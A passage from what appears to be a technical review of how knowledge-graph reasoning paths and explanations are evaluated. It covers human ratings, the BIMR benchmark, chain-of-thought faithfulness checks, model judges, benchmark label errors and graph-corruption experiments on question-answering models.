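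The validity score of 89.20 is an average rating, apparently divided by five, rather than the percentage of valid paths. If the 150 ratings add up to 669, their average is 4.46, and 4.46 / 5 is 89.2%. Seven of the eight human scores in the table match a whole-number total in this way. On this scale, a path that everyone rated "not at all valid" would still score 20%. The midpoint is 60%, so the from-scratch generator's 60.13, an average rating of 3.01, is close to the middle. If the scale is adjusted so that the lowest rating counts as 0% and the highest as 100%, validity is 86.5% for the pretrained generator and 50.2% for the from-scratch one, and relevance is 84.4% and 63.2%.

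The average also doesn't show how the ratings were spread. It could come from 69 fives and 81 fours, with nobody objecting to any path, or from 43 paths with full marks and seven with only ones and twos, in which case about one path in seven was bad. Someone deciding whether to trust a displayed path would want to know which. Wang and colleagues give neither the distribution nor a measure of how well the raters agreed.

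Even so, pretraining on ordinary text clearly led to paths that people find more valid. The 29-point gap in validity between the two generators on CommonsenseQA would be about four times its standard error even if the ratings were as widely spread as the averages permit.

### Scoring one path by hand

One of the sample questions asks where you would find magazines alongside many other printed works. For the correct choice, "bookstore", the pretrained generator wrote:

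magazine → IsA → book → AtLocation → bookstore

The path links the two given entities, and its entities and relations all appear in ConceptNet, so it gets full marks for form. If ConceptNet contains the second triple but not the first, the path is novel, and its triple score is the scorer's rating of (magazine, IsA, book). If ConceptNet contains both triples, the path is not novel and has no triple score.

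Human raters could easily disagree about this path. A magazine is not strictly a book, so one rater might give it 2 for validity, another who reads "book" loosely might give it 4, and a third might give it 3, for an average of 3, or 60%. All three could reasonably give it 5 for relevance, or 100%, because it leads from magazines to a place that sells printed works. The doubtful triple lowers the path's validity but also makes it novel.

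### Good paths to wrong answers

For the same question, the generator also produces paths to "doctor", "market", "train station" and "mortuary". A path such as (magazine, AtLocation, train station) would be true and on topic, since many stations sell magazines, but it ends at a wrong answer.

Four of the five choices in every CommonsenseQA question are wrong, so four-fifths of the generated paths end at wrong answers. A random sample of 50 paths would contain about 40 of these. Even if every rater gave the other ten full marks, those 40 would need average ratings of about 4.3 for validity and 4.2 for relevance to produce the published figures. Most of the paths the raters approved of therefore probably led to wrong answers, although Wang and colleagues do not report ratings for right and wrong answers separately.

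This limits what we can learn about explanations from the ratings, though it is not a fault in the generator, because a system that compares five choices needs true information about each of them. A path supports an answer only if it favours that answer over the alternatives, and neither rating measures that. The published samples do not help either, because they cover 13 questions and show only paths to the correct choice.

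### Novel triples and true triples

Novelty depends on an exact lookup, which makes it sensitive to wording. Jastrzębski and colleagues give the example of (egg, IsA, food), whose near-duplicate in the training data is (egg, IsA, type of food). They proposed measuring instead how far a triple *a* is from a stored triple *b*:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = ‖**h**<sub>a</sub> − **h**<sub>b</sub>‖ + ‖**t**<sub>a</sub> − **t**<sub>b</sub>‖

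Here **h** and **t** are again the vectors for the first and second entities. The distance to the closest stored triples indicates how new a triple is, so a rewording of a stored triple would score low. This distance is a rough guide, and its correlation with human judgements of novelty was between 0.22 and 0.47.

Longer paths are also more likely to count as novel, because a single triple missing from the graph makes the whole path novel. If half of all generated triples were missing, independently of one another, 50% of one-hop paths and 87.5% of three-hop paths would be novel.

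A false triple raises novelty as much as a true one. In one sample, the from-scratch generator produced the claim that committing perjury causes people to make peace. More than half of that generator's paths were novel, but their average validity was around the midpoint of the scale.

Novelty is still worth measuring, because a generator meant to fill gaps has to write triples that the graph lacks. A generator with no novelty could never supply the missing fact that a cave is a geological feature, and there would be little reason to prefer it to a search program. The pretrained generator also did well on novelty and validity together. Its sampled paths had an average rating of 4.46, so at most 27% of them can have averaged 3, the midpoint, or less. Since about 76% of all paths were novel, roughly half or more should have been both novel and rated above the midpoint. If the raters had judged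 each triple missing from the graph separately, the study would have shown more directly how many of the generator's additions are true.

### Interpretability and the classifier

None of the seven measures covers interpretability. The evidence for it is the sample paths for those 13 questions, and some of those paths are poor explanations. One question asks what is likely to satisfy someone's curiosity. The path to the correct choice, "hear news", goes from curiosity to "find information", then to "read", and then to "hear news" by a reversed HasPrerequisite link. The last hop means that you must read to hear news, which is false. The step through "read" also fits a wrong choice, "read book", at least as well.

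The raters judged the words of a path, whereas the classifier receives only the average of GPT-2's internal states. That average includes the states for the two entities GPT-2 was given at the start, so part of it would be there whatever path GPT-2 wrote.

The gain in accuracy could come from the facts in the path or from GPT-2's general associations with words such as "magazine" and "bookstore". Testing a generator trained from scratch can't separate the two, because starting from random weights removes those associations but also makes the paths worse. A better test would keep the pretrained model and the two entities but replace the text between them with an irrelevant path. If accuracy stayed about the same, the facts in the path could not have contributed much to the gain. *SalKG* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) later estimated the influence of individual paths in a model that uses this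 generator.

### Rating paths without a question-answering system

In *CO-NNECT*, Becker, Korfhage and colleagues (2021) focused on path quality. They wrote that earlier systems, including the one by Wang and colleagues, had not directly evaluated their paths. That overlooks the 2020 human ratings, but their study is more informative than those ratings in several respects.

The task was to find the unstated knowledge that connects two sentences. For "The car was too old" and "The engine broke down", a good path is the single triple (car, HasA, engine). CO-NNECT combines two models trained on ConceptNet. A classifier predicts a direct relation between two concepts, and a generator, also based on GPT-2, builds paths of up to three hops when the classifier finds no relation. Unlike the 2020 path generator, the classifier can label two concepts as unrelated, because its training data included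 random pairs with that label. Adding those pairs lowered its F1 by about seven points, which suggests that recognising when two concepts are unrelated is difficult.

Two annotators with a linguistic background judged paths for 100 sentence pairs from each of two collections of arguments. They had five options, from "very relevant" to "misleading", and a third expert settled disagreements. The results for the first collection were as follows.

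| Source of the path | Pairs with a path | Relevant or very relevant | Not relevant or misleading | Expresses unstated knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation classifier | 74% | 89% | 3% | 80% |
| Path generator | 64% | 77% | 5% | 78% |
| Search in ConceptNet | 88% | 58% | 15% | 57% |

Unlike an average rating, these figures show how often a path is bad. They also include retrieved paths, which the 2020 ratings did not. Searching the graph connected more pairs than either model but gave worse paths, partly because 71% of its links were the vague relation RelatedTo. Raman and colleagues also got low ratings for retrieved paths.

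The annotators preferred short paths. For each collection, Becker and colleagues took ten sentence pairs where the classifier produced a direct link and the generator a longer path. The annotators chose the direct link for nine of the ten pairs in each collection. In the first collection, all ten longer paths contained an irrelevant or uninformative step and half contained a misleading one, but three included an important concept that the direct link left out. The samples are tiny, but they suggest a conflict between brevity and completeness, as in the one-hop path from fungus to cave.

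Becker and colleagues also compared the paths automatically with reference annotations, and the results did not always match people's preferences. In one comparison, based on word vectors, the paths found by searching ConceptNet had a similarity of 0.66 to the references and CO-NNECT's paths had 0.58, although the annotators had judged the searched paths the least relevant. A good path can differ from the reference because there are often several valid ways to connect two sentences.

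For all its advantages, the study cannot address faithfulness. There was no question-answering system, so there was no computation for the paths to explain.

### Filling gaps in later systems

Missing facts were still a problem for path-based systems in 2026, and the methods for handling them differ in what a reader can inspect. Generate-on-Graph, a system from 2024, has the language model write missing triples from its parametric knowledge. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) describes XoG, a system that looks for them using patterns in the graph instead. If the graph does not record Prince William's spouse, XoG can still propose "spouse" as a relation because other people in the graph have one. A model trained on the graph then ranks candidate entities to complete the triple, and the language model chooses among them.

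After 40% of the triples on the answer paths were randomly removed, XoG with GPT-4 as the language model answered 83.5% of WebQSP questions and 64.7% of CWQ questions correctly, compared with 80.3% and 60.4% for Generate-on-Graph. When XoG could use only links stored in the graph, its WebQSP score with GPT-3.5 fell from 77.6% to 62.0%, so the restored links helped the weaker model a great deal.

Restored paths matter less to a strong model. On the same damaged graphs, XoG with GPT-5.5 scored 83.8% on WebQSP and 75.9% on CWQ, while GPT-5.5 without any graph scored 79.1% and 74.0%. El Khatib and Difallah argue from such comparisons that memorised facts are not the main source of XoG's gains. But the 1.9-point difference on CWQ shows that most of those questions did not need any path, restored or not. A restored triple is also a prediction, even if it is based on patterns in the graph, and a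 display that doesn't mark it as one would mislead readers about its source.

*Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) addresses a different kind of gap. Programs that build graphs from text often leave nodes such as "butterfly" and "adult butterflies" unlinked. The paper's system, INSES, temporarily links nodes with similar vectors during a search, and a language model discards unhelpful results. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 32% to 44% with these links. The links show only similarity, not a named relation, so a reader has less to check than in an ordinary triple. Gao and Metaxas warn that the method can produce spurious connections. A permanent link between "butterflies" and "female butterflies" could lead a system to conclude that all butterflies lay eggs.

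*Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) uses a graph neural network to turn part of the graph into vectors that go into the language model's prompt, instead of writing out missing triples. This may make the model less dependent on any one link, but readers get no completed path to inspect.

A count of novel paths also ignores that some gaps matter more than others. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed different kinds of triples while keeping the questions the same. Removing triples next to the answer hurt performance most, while removing context around the question's entities often made no difference and sometimes helped.

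Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, checked the added triples themselves. Researchers had deleted known triples from the graph, so Kang, Fu and Zhao could count how many of a system's additions restored one. With 40% of the crucial triples deleted, only 2.6% of Generate-on-Graph's additions for CWQ and 13.5% of those for WebQSP matched a deleted triple exactly. Their own system, TGComplete, which adds a triple only if it finds support in Wikipedia, reached 15.2% and 21.4%. Exact matching is strict, since a true triple can differ from the deleted one.

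Requiring textual support excludes many true triples. Kang and colleagues searched all 6,040 articles in their collection and found no supporting passage for 76% to 96% of the correct additions in their main tests. Validity ratings like those from 2020 would be hard to obtain here, because most people can judge from memory whether bookstores sell books, but few can judge an obscure fact from Freebase that way. Two annotators examined 120 answers without knowing which system had produced them, and could verify only 5.0% of Generate-on-Graph's and 6.7% of TGComplete's.

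The added triples also seem to have made little difference to accuracy. Kang and colleagues checked which of Generate-on-Graph's correct answers on CWQ could be reached through the graph. Triples already in the graph were enough to reach 66.1% of them. Another 30.5% couldn't be reached even with the added triples, so the language model must have supplied those answers directly. The remaining 3.4% could be reached only by using an added triple that had no textual support. These figures describe the routes available in the graph, which the model may not have followed.

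## Grading paths against human labels, reference paths and model judges

Rating a new sample of paths by hand for every system is slow, and two groups of raters may not apply the same standard. A benchmark fixes the standard in advance, so a program can grade as many paths as needed. Some benchmarks rely on human labels, some compare each path with a reference path, and some have a language model grade the paths. Studies using these methods have found that right answers often come with poor paths, but flaws in the grading standards explain part of this finding.

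### Labelling rules instead of paths

Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, built BIMR, a benchmark of human labels. It tests models that fill in missing facts rather than answer natural-language questions. A model receives an entity and a relation, such as (Bob Seger, instrument, ?), and must supply the missing entity, here "piano". Many of the tested models follow links in the graph one at a time, starting from Bob Seger, and the path serves as the explanation.

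A path can be a bad explanation even when the answer is right. Asked for the actor Chuck Connors's manner of death, one model correctly answered "natural causes", but its path went through Los Angeles, and the city where someone was born or died has no bearing on how they died. The path leads to the right answer only because many people in the graph were born and died in Los Angeles, and natural causes are the most common manner of death. When Lv and colleagues labelled such paths by hand, they found more than 60% unreasonable.

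To turn this kind of check into a benchmark, Lv and colleagues took 176,524 triples from the public knowledge graph Wikidata and set aside 5% as test facts. A program then searched the remaining triples for every path of up to three hops between the two entities of each test fact. It found about 16 million paths, far too many to label, so the researchers removed the entities and kept only the relations, assuming that the relations largely determine whether a path makes sense. This left 96,019 rules, each made up of a relation path and the relation it is supposed to support.

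People labelled only 15,458 of these rules, which cover about 90% of the paths. AnyBURL, a program that searches graphs for rules, had found all 15,458 and given each a confidence of at least 1%, meaning that the rule's conclusion holds at least 1% of the time when its conditions do. The other rules received a default score of 0.005 or 0.069, based on trial labels for 500 rules of each kind.

For each of the 15,458 rules, annotators rated up to ten real paths, 102,694 in total, as reasonable (1 point), partly reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). The rule's score is the average. One rule is that if a person is married to a film's producer, that person acted in the film. It correctly links *Veer-Zaara* to Rani Mukherjee, the wife of producer Aditya Chopra, but it scored 0 because marriage to a producer is no reason to expect someone to be in the cast.

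Another rule infers a musician's instrument from the musician's occupation. Sheryl Crow is a guitarist and guitarists use guitars, so Crow plays the guitar. Annotators gave that path 1 point but the same argument about Carly Simon only 0.5. Averaging over several paths reduces the effect of such inconsistencies.

### From labels to a score

BIMR combines two measures. Path recall (PR) is the share of test facts for which the model finds at least one path to the correct entity. Local interpretability (LI) is the average score of those paths, using the model's top-ranked path for each fact. Global interpretability (GI) is their product:

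GI = PR × LI

Suppose there are 1,000 test facts. MINERVA, a model that learns by trial and error to walk through a graph, has a path recall of 70.7%, so it finds paths for 707 of them. Those paths score 0.281 on average, for a total of about 199 out of a possible 1,000. This matches the published GI of 19.8, apart from rounding. NeuralLP, which learns rules, averages 0.804 but finds paths for only 102 facts, so its total is about 82 and its GI is 8.2. Without path recall in the formula, NeuralLP would seem by far the most interpretable model, even though it finds no path for about 90% of the facts.

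| Model | Correct entity ranked first | PR | LI | GI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralLP | 19.0 | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| MINERVA | 37.5 | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| MultiHop-DistMult | 41.8 | 89.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 |
| RuleGuider-DistMult | 38.8 | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| AnyBURL | 45.9 | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| Upper bound (best available path for every fact) | – | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

RuleGuider had the highest GI of the models that walk through the graph, which Lv and colleagues call multi-hop reasoning models. It is a version of MultiHop that also earns rewards for following high-confidence rules. Despite its higher GI, it ranked the correct entity first less often than MultiHop, so a model with better paths does not always give better answers. AnyBURL, which applies its rules directly, had the highest GI overall and ranked the correct entity first most often.

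The upper bound, found by choosing the best path in the graph for every fact, averages only 63.4, so the graph often contains no fully reasonable path. Some relations, such as cause of death, are hard to infer from anything else. A system that must always show a path will therefore sometimes show a bad one, however well it searches.

One limitation of BIMR is that it grades a path to the correct entity even if the model ranked a different entity first. MINERVA found a path to the correct entity for 70.7% of the facts but ranked that entity first for only 37.5%. So for about a third of the facts, the graded path supports an answer that the model did not rank first.

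### Rule confidence as a substitute for labels

Human labels exist only for this graph, so Lv and colleagues also tried to do without them. They ran four rule-mining programs and converted each rule's confidence into one of the three grades, using cut-offs chosen to match human labels as closely as possible. Any rule a program did not find scored 0.

To check both versions of the benchmark, people directly rated a sample of 300 paths from each model. GI scores based on human-labelled rules differed from these direct ratings by 1.8 points on average. Scores based on mined rules were off by 11.8 to 18.5 points, a large error when most path-walking models score between 20 and 31. MINERVA, for example, had a GI of 25.3 by direct rating but 5.4 with AnyBURL's rules and 0.4 with rules from another program, AMIE+.

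Mined rules did worst on the path-walking models, which often use rules that the mining programs miss. Confidence is also the wrong quantity in principle, because it measures how often a conclusion holds. A coincidence such as the one in Los Angeles could get a fairly high score if it is common enough.

The human-labelled version is accurate on average but can still put two models in the wrong order. It gave AMIE+ 32.4 and RuleGuider 30.6, whereas the direct ratings gave AMIE+ 26.5 and RuleGuider 30.1. AnyBURL's rule list determined which rules received human labels, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but it also came first in the direct ratings.

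### Can language models recognise a valid path?

In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied how language models answer natural-language questions using chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. They call the reasoning "faithful" if its facts are correct, each step follows from the one before, and it leads to the right answer, so they too use "faithful" to mean groundedness.

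In their first test, each model was given a question from CWQ, its answer and a path, and had to say whether the path was valid. The valid paths came from the dataset's reference queries. The team made invalid ones by replacing entities with wrong ones, shuffling the order of the triples, or substituting a path from another question. The table shows each model's accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples.

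| Model | Valid path | Wrong entity | Shuffled triples | Path from another question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 33B | 83.5% | 99.4% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 92.8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 70.3% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 14B | 62.4% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 98.4% | 88.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.0% | 98.7% | 90.1% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| LLaMA2 70B | 18.8% | 99.5% | 95.9% | 97.6% | 78.0% |
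| Qwen 7B | 94.9% | 94.7% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 74.8% |

Nguyen and colleagues are too generous to some of the models when they conclude from the averages that language models know what valid reasoning looks like. Three of the four kinds of path are invalid and all four count equally, so a model that always answered "no" would score 75%. LLaMA2 scored only three points higher and rejected four out of five valid paths. Vicuna and ChatGPT could clearly tell valid paths from invalid ones, although even ChatGPT rejected three out of ten valid paths.

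### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In the second test, the models had to write their own reasoning as numbered steps. The questions were 1,421 from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, another question set based on Freebase, and all needed at least two hops. A program then searched the graph for the triple closest to each step, using the score

(τ + ε<sub>h</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>) / 3

where τ is the similarity between the step and the triple when both are converted to vectors, and ε<sub>h</sub> and ε<sub>t</sub> measure how fully the names of the triple's first and second entities appear in the step. A step failed as a factual error if its best match scored below 0.7. If all the steps passed, the program checked that each triple began where the previous one ended and that the last one reached a correct answer.

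The table gives F1 scores for the answers and for the reasoning. The gap is the difference between them.

| Model | CWQ: answer / reasoning | Gap | GrailQA: answer / reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 / 25.2 | 11.3 | 16.4 / 2.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.5 / 19.4 | 13.1 | 13.4 / 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 40.4 / 27.4 | 13.0 | 18.8 / 2.1 | 16.7 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 / 15.9 | 28.6 | 18.3 / 1.0 | 17.3 |
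| LLaMA2 70B | 49.8 / 34.0 | 15.8 | 22.1 / 2.9 | 19.2 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 / 37.1 | 12.7 | 23.7 / 4.2 | 19.5 |

The average gap was 15.76 points on CWQ and 16.44 on GrailQA. ChatGPT answered 48.2% of all CWQ questions correctly but gave acceptable reasoning for only 35.9%, so at least a quarter of its correct answers came with reasoning that failed the check. The same calculation for GrailQA gives at least 82%.

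Some failures are genuine. One question asked for the currency of the country where the Brazilian cruzado was also used. The model wrote that the cruzado was Brazil's currency from 1986 to 1989, then that Brazil is the country where it was used, and answered "Brazilian real". The answer is right, but the second step repeats the first, and neither step mentions the real.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that the gap grows with model size and suggest that larger models may be able to answer without reasoning. The pattern roughly holds on GrailQA but not on CWQ, where ChatGPT, thought to be the largest model, had the second-smallest gap. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems.

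### True steps that fail the check

Other failures come from the checking program. When a question asked where the author of *The Story of My Life* died, the model wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut. The reference answer is Easton, a town in Connecticut, so the step is true but less specific. The triple closest to this step scored 0.57 because the step did not contain the name "Easton", and the program marked both the reasoning and the answer as wrong.

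The graph used for checking was also far smaller than Freebase. To save space, Nguyen and colleagues built it only from triples used in the reference queries for the test questions. A model could therefore state a true fact that Freebase contains and still fail the check because the smaller graph left that fact out.

To measure such errors, two PhD students graded 100 of ChatGPT's responses to CWQ questions. The program passed 83.9% of the responses whose reasoning the students accepted, and they agreed with 95.4% of its passes. If the same rates held for all of ChatGPT's CWQ responses, about 41% would have acceptable reasoning instead of 36%, and ChatGPT's gap would shrink from 12 points to about 7. This rough estimate suggests that a sizeable part of the gap comes from the program's errors.

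Even this comparison may understate the problem, because the students worked from the same reference paths and were told to mark reasoning as incorrect if a step contained an entity or relation missing from those paths. They could catch mistakes in matching text to triples, but they too would have rejected sound reasoning that followed a different path.

### Language models as judges

A language model can grade a path, or a sentence describing one, without matching it to stored triples. This takes little work, but the usefulness of the grades depends on how closely they agree with people's.

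*Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues, 2025) tested this on rules mined from Freebase. Language models put the rules into plain English, for example "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range". Three people scored the correctness of each sentence from 1 to 5, and two language models scored the same sentences. The team compared the scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two judges put everything in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

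| Judge | Sentences written by GPT-4o mini | Sentences written by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.528 | 0.221 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.498 | 0.429 |

Agreement with human raters was moderate at best and depended on which model had written the sentences. GPT-4o mini's ratings matched human ratings passably for its own sentences but poorly for Gemini's. Gemini's sentences were also better, averaging 4.67 out of 5 from human raters, and sentences are harder to rank when nearly all of them are good.

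A longer paper, also called *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025), describes a more careful procedure. The prompt defines each score and includes three graded examples and specific questions, such as whether every entity in the rule appears in the sentence. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores each sentence three times. On 100 rules, the correlation with people's scores reached 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the scores themselves and allows for chance agreement, was 0.59. The judge was thus better at ranking sentences than at matching people's scores.

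These results concern whether a sentence states a rule correctly, which is easier to check than whether the rule is a good reason for its conclusion. The human annotators also rated how logical each rule was, which is much closer to the question in BIMR, but the team compared the model judges with people only on correctness. A judge that does well on correctness could still accept the rule about producers' spouses if the sentence states it accurately.

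*MultiHal* (Lavrinovics, Hose and colleagues, 2025) used a model to judge paths directly. The researchers searched Wikidata for paths between entities in a question and entities in its answer and found about 140,000. GPT-4o mini picked out the most relevant paths and rated them from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (directly addresses the question). Only paths rated 4 or 5 went into the final dataset, which has 25,905 paths for 7,095 questions.

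To check the ratings, Lavrinovics and colleagues gave rated paths to Gemini 2.0 Flash, had it answer the questions, and measured how similar its answers were to the correct ones. The correlation between rating and similarity was 0.485, so higher-rated paths tended to accompany better answers. This is useful for choosing what to put in a prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the ratings match human judgement. The questions came from several older collections, and average ratings ranged from below 2 for one collection of word definitions to above 4 for questions about entertainment. Part of the correlation may arise because some collections are easier than others.

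The support rates for KG-TRACES's source tags also came from a model judge, so they depend on that judge's accuracy. GPT6-Sol is much newer than the models in these tests, so their correlations don't show how well it agrees with people.

### Errors in the reference answers

A path can also get a bad grade because the reference answer is wrong. The audit by Zhang and colleagues, which found only about half of the sampled WebQSP and CWQ items correct, covered more than 1,000 items from 16 question sets. The average across the sets was 57% correct. For GrailQA the figure was 30%, but only 60 items were sampled, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 43%. Nguyen and colleagues measured their gaps on CWQ and GrailQA.

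Outdated labels, such as the one for Peru's president, are only one kind of error. WebQSP's answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005, so a path that ends at any place counts as wrong. "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, one in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace*, or several athletes. Another question asks what the Australian dollar is called, and exact-match grading would accept "AUD" but not "Australian dollar".

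These errors also affect what a high score means. KG-TRACES's first answer matched the label for 87.1% of WebQSP questions. If only 52% of the questions are sound, as in the audited sample, then for at least 35% of all questions, the system matched the label even though the item was faulty. Some of those matches may be legitimate, for example when a label lists one of several correct answers. Others could come from training on data with the same mistakes.

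Correct labels are also not enough to test whether paths help. FreeBaseQA had the best result in the audit, with 98.67% of its sampled items correct, but GPT-4o answered 90.39% of its questions without any graph. Such a dataset can be used to check answers, but it leaves little room for paths to improve them.

Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions based on Wikidata. A language model wrote each question along with its answer, the supporting triples and a query. The team kept the question only if the query returned that answer. In a sample of 300, 96.3% were correct. Anyone can rerun the queries as Wikidata changes, which should help catch outdated answers.

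The grading method matters even when the data are good. On KGQAGen-10k, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 47.4% when answers had to match exactly and 57.0% when GPT-4o mini also accepted answers with the same meaning. So a gap between answer scores and path scores is hard to interpret if one grader is stricter than the other.

The audit covered questions and answers but not paths. A correct answer can have an unsuitable reference path, so the share of items fit for grading paths could be lower than the percentages above.

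### One reference path and many valid ones

Many questions have more than one good path. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a question about Justin Bieber's brother. The reference path goes from Justin to his father, Jeremy Bieber, and then to Jaxon. A single triple naming Jaxon as Justin's sibling would support the answer just as well, but it would fail any strict comparison because it shares no triples with the reference path.

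In *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (October 2026) measured how common alternative paths are in PathQuestion and PathQuestion-Large, two 2018 sets of template-written questions with reference answers and reference paths. Both sets normally use a small graph cut from a larger one. Hernandez and colleagues restored the larger graph and changed nothing else, which increased PathQuestion's graph from 3,377 triples to 375,444.

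On the larger graph, 84% of PathQuestion's 7,105 questions gained at least one new path that follows the same relations as the reference path, and 75% gained new answers. One question asks for the child of Shah Shuja's parent. The reference path goes from Shah Shuja to his parent and back, so he is the only accepted answer. In the larger graph, the same two relations also lead to his brothers Aurangzeb, Dara Shikoh and Murad Baksh. Most readers would consider them better answers, but the benchmark counts them as wrong.

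The audit also included a search program that is given the correct answers and takes the shortest route to one of them, so it always reaches a correct answer through triples that exist in the graph. Hernandez and colleagues compared its paths with the reference paths using an overlap score that is 1 when the triples are identical and 0 when none match. For PathQuestion, the overlap was 0.720 on the small graph and 0.465 on the larger one. For PathQuestion-Large on its small graph, the overlap was 0.485, lower than the 0.550 for a program that chose links at random.

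A random walk can score higher than a perfect search on this measure because many of the reference paths visit the same entity more than once. In PathQuestion-Large, 95.2% of the three-hop reference paths do. For 33.0% of its questions, the entity in the question is itself an accepted answer, so the shortest correct path has no hops. In such cases, a low overlap score is weak evidence that a path is bad.

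Some reference paths contradict the question. One question in PathQuestion asks for the sex of Claudius's husband, but the reference path goes to his wife, Aelia Paetina, and ends at "female". The template had replaced the neutral relation "spouse" with "husband", so a system that followed the wording would look for a man and fail.

Hernandez and colleagues also regraded four models, giving credit for any path in the larger graph that follows the reference relations. Three of the models are small language models that choose one link at a time without special training. The fourth is MINERVA, which was trained on this graph. The table shows the overlap scores for PathQuestion.

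| Model | Compared with the reference paths | Compared with all paths that follow the reference relations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.368 | 0.520 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.415 | 0.605 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.376 | 0.609 |
| MINERVA | 0.393 | 0.531 |

All four scores rose considerably, so the narrow standard had missed much acceptable behaviour. The scores are still far from 1, probably partly because the models made real mistakes. But even under the broader standard, a sound path counts as wrong if it uses different relations, such as a direct sibling link. The models in these experiments also moved through a graph, so the results do not show whether newer language models have the gap between answers and written reasoning that Nguyen and colleagues found.

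Accepting every path that reaches the right answer would instead be too lenient, because it would approve the path through Los Angeles. BIMR avoids both errors by grading each rule on its merits, so several paths to the same fact can score well, while one that reaches it by coincidence can score 0. This required more than 100,000 human labels for a single graph of about 16,000 entities, and BIMR has no labels for questions in ordinary language.

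### What a grade leaves out

Suppose two models give the same answer and display the same path, but only one would change its answer if the path were removed. BIMR gives both models the same score because it scores the rule, whichever model uses it. Grading against a reference path or with a model judge would also rate them equally, since both methods grade only what the models display.

A low grade is also a poor measure of whether the model relied on the path. Models like MINERVA reach an entity by following a path to it, so the path through Los Angeles may accurately record how the model reached "natural causes", even though it is a bad reason for the answer.

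Likewise, the model that answered "Brazilian real" may have relied on its first written step to identify Brazil, even though its reasoning failed the check. Testing this requires changing the step or the graph and seeing whether the answer changes.

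## Corrupting the knowledge graph under trained graph-based models

In 2020, Raman and colleagues tested whether graph-based models need a graph that makes sense. They trained each model with the original ConceptNet, froze its weights, and then altered the whole graph so that its triples would make less sense to a person. A model that reasons over facts as people do should answer fewer questions correctly after this change. On OpenBookQA, accuracy hardly changed. On CommonsenseQA, simple corruptions eliminated the accuracy gain from using the graph, but a corruption designed to protect accuracy preserved about half of that gain.

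### The models and how they pick a path to display

Like the 2020 path-generator system, both tested models combine a text vector with a graph vector. Their text vector comes from the language model BERT-Base. The simpler model, Relation Network (RN), also computes its graph vector as that system does, by taking an attention-weighted average of paths.

The other model is MHGRN, short for multi-hop graph relation network. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, designed it because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of hops, so a model that lists every path soon becomes too slow. MHGRN sends messages along all paths up to a set length without listing them. Apart from scaling factors, the message from entity *j* to entity *i* along the relations *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>k</sub> is

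α · **W**<sub>r<sub>k</sub></sub> … **W**<sub>r<sub>1</sub></sub> **x**<sub>j</sub>, where α = β(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>k</sub>, **s**) · γ(type of *j*, type of *i*, **s**)

Here **x**<sub>j</sub> is the vector for the starting entity, each relation has its own learned matrix **W**, and **s** is the text vector. The attention weight α combines β, which depends on the relations, and γ, which depends on whether each end of the path is an entity from the question, the answer choice or neither.

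MHGRN explains an answer by taking the answer entity and the path length with the highest weights, then displaying the path with the largest α. Feng and colleagues say this gives their model the interpretability of path-based models, and they support the claim with two questions that it answered correctly. But α ignores the entities in the middle of a path, as the vectors for retrieved paths did in the 2020 path-generator system.

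The attention seems to help on average. With RoBERTa as the text encoder, MHGRN answered 74.45% of the CommonsenseQA development questions correctly, compared with 73.26% without this attention and 73.07% for RoBERTa alone. The gain over RoBERTa alone is about 17 of the 1,221 questions.

### Five corruptions

Raman and colleagues used four simple corruptions and one learned one. The examples in the last column are invented.

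| Corruption | What it does | What (child, AtLocation, classroom) could become |
|---|---|---|
| Relation swapping | Two randomly chosen triples exchange their relations | (child, UsedFor, classroom) |
| Relation replacement | The relation changes to the one that a scoring model finds least likely | (child, Causes, classroom) |
| Edge rewiring | The second entity changes to one with no link to the first | (child, AtLocation, volcano) |
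| Edge deletion | The triple disappears, and only ten triples remain in the whole graph | Nothing |
| Learned replacement | A trained program chooses an unlikely relation that keeps accuracy high | (child, NotDesires, classroom) |

The program behind the learned replacement works by trial and error. At each step it receives a random entity, selects one of that entity's triples, and picks a new relation from those the scoring model rates least likely. From time to time the question-answering model answers questions with the altered graph, and the program's reward is higher the closer those answers are to the correct ones.

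To measure how far a corrupted graph had moved from the original in meaning, the team used the aggregated triple score (ATS):

ATS = (1 / |*T*′|) Σ *s*(*e*<sub>1</sub>, *r*, *e*<sub>2</sub>)

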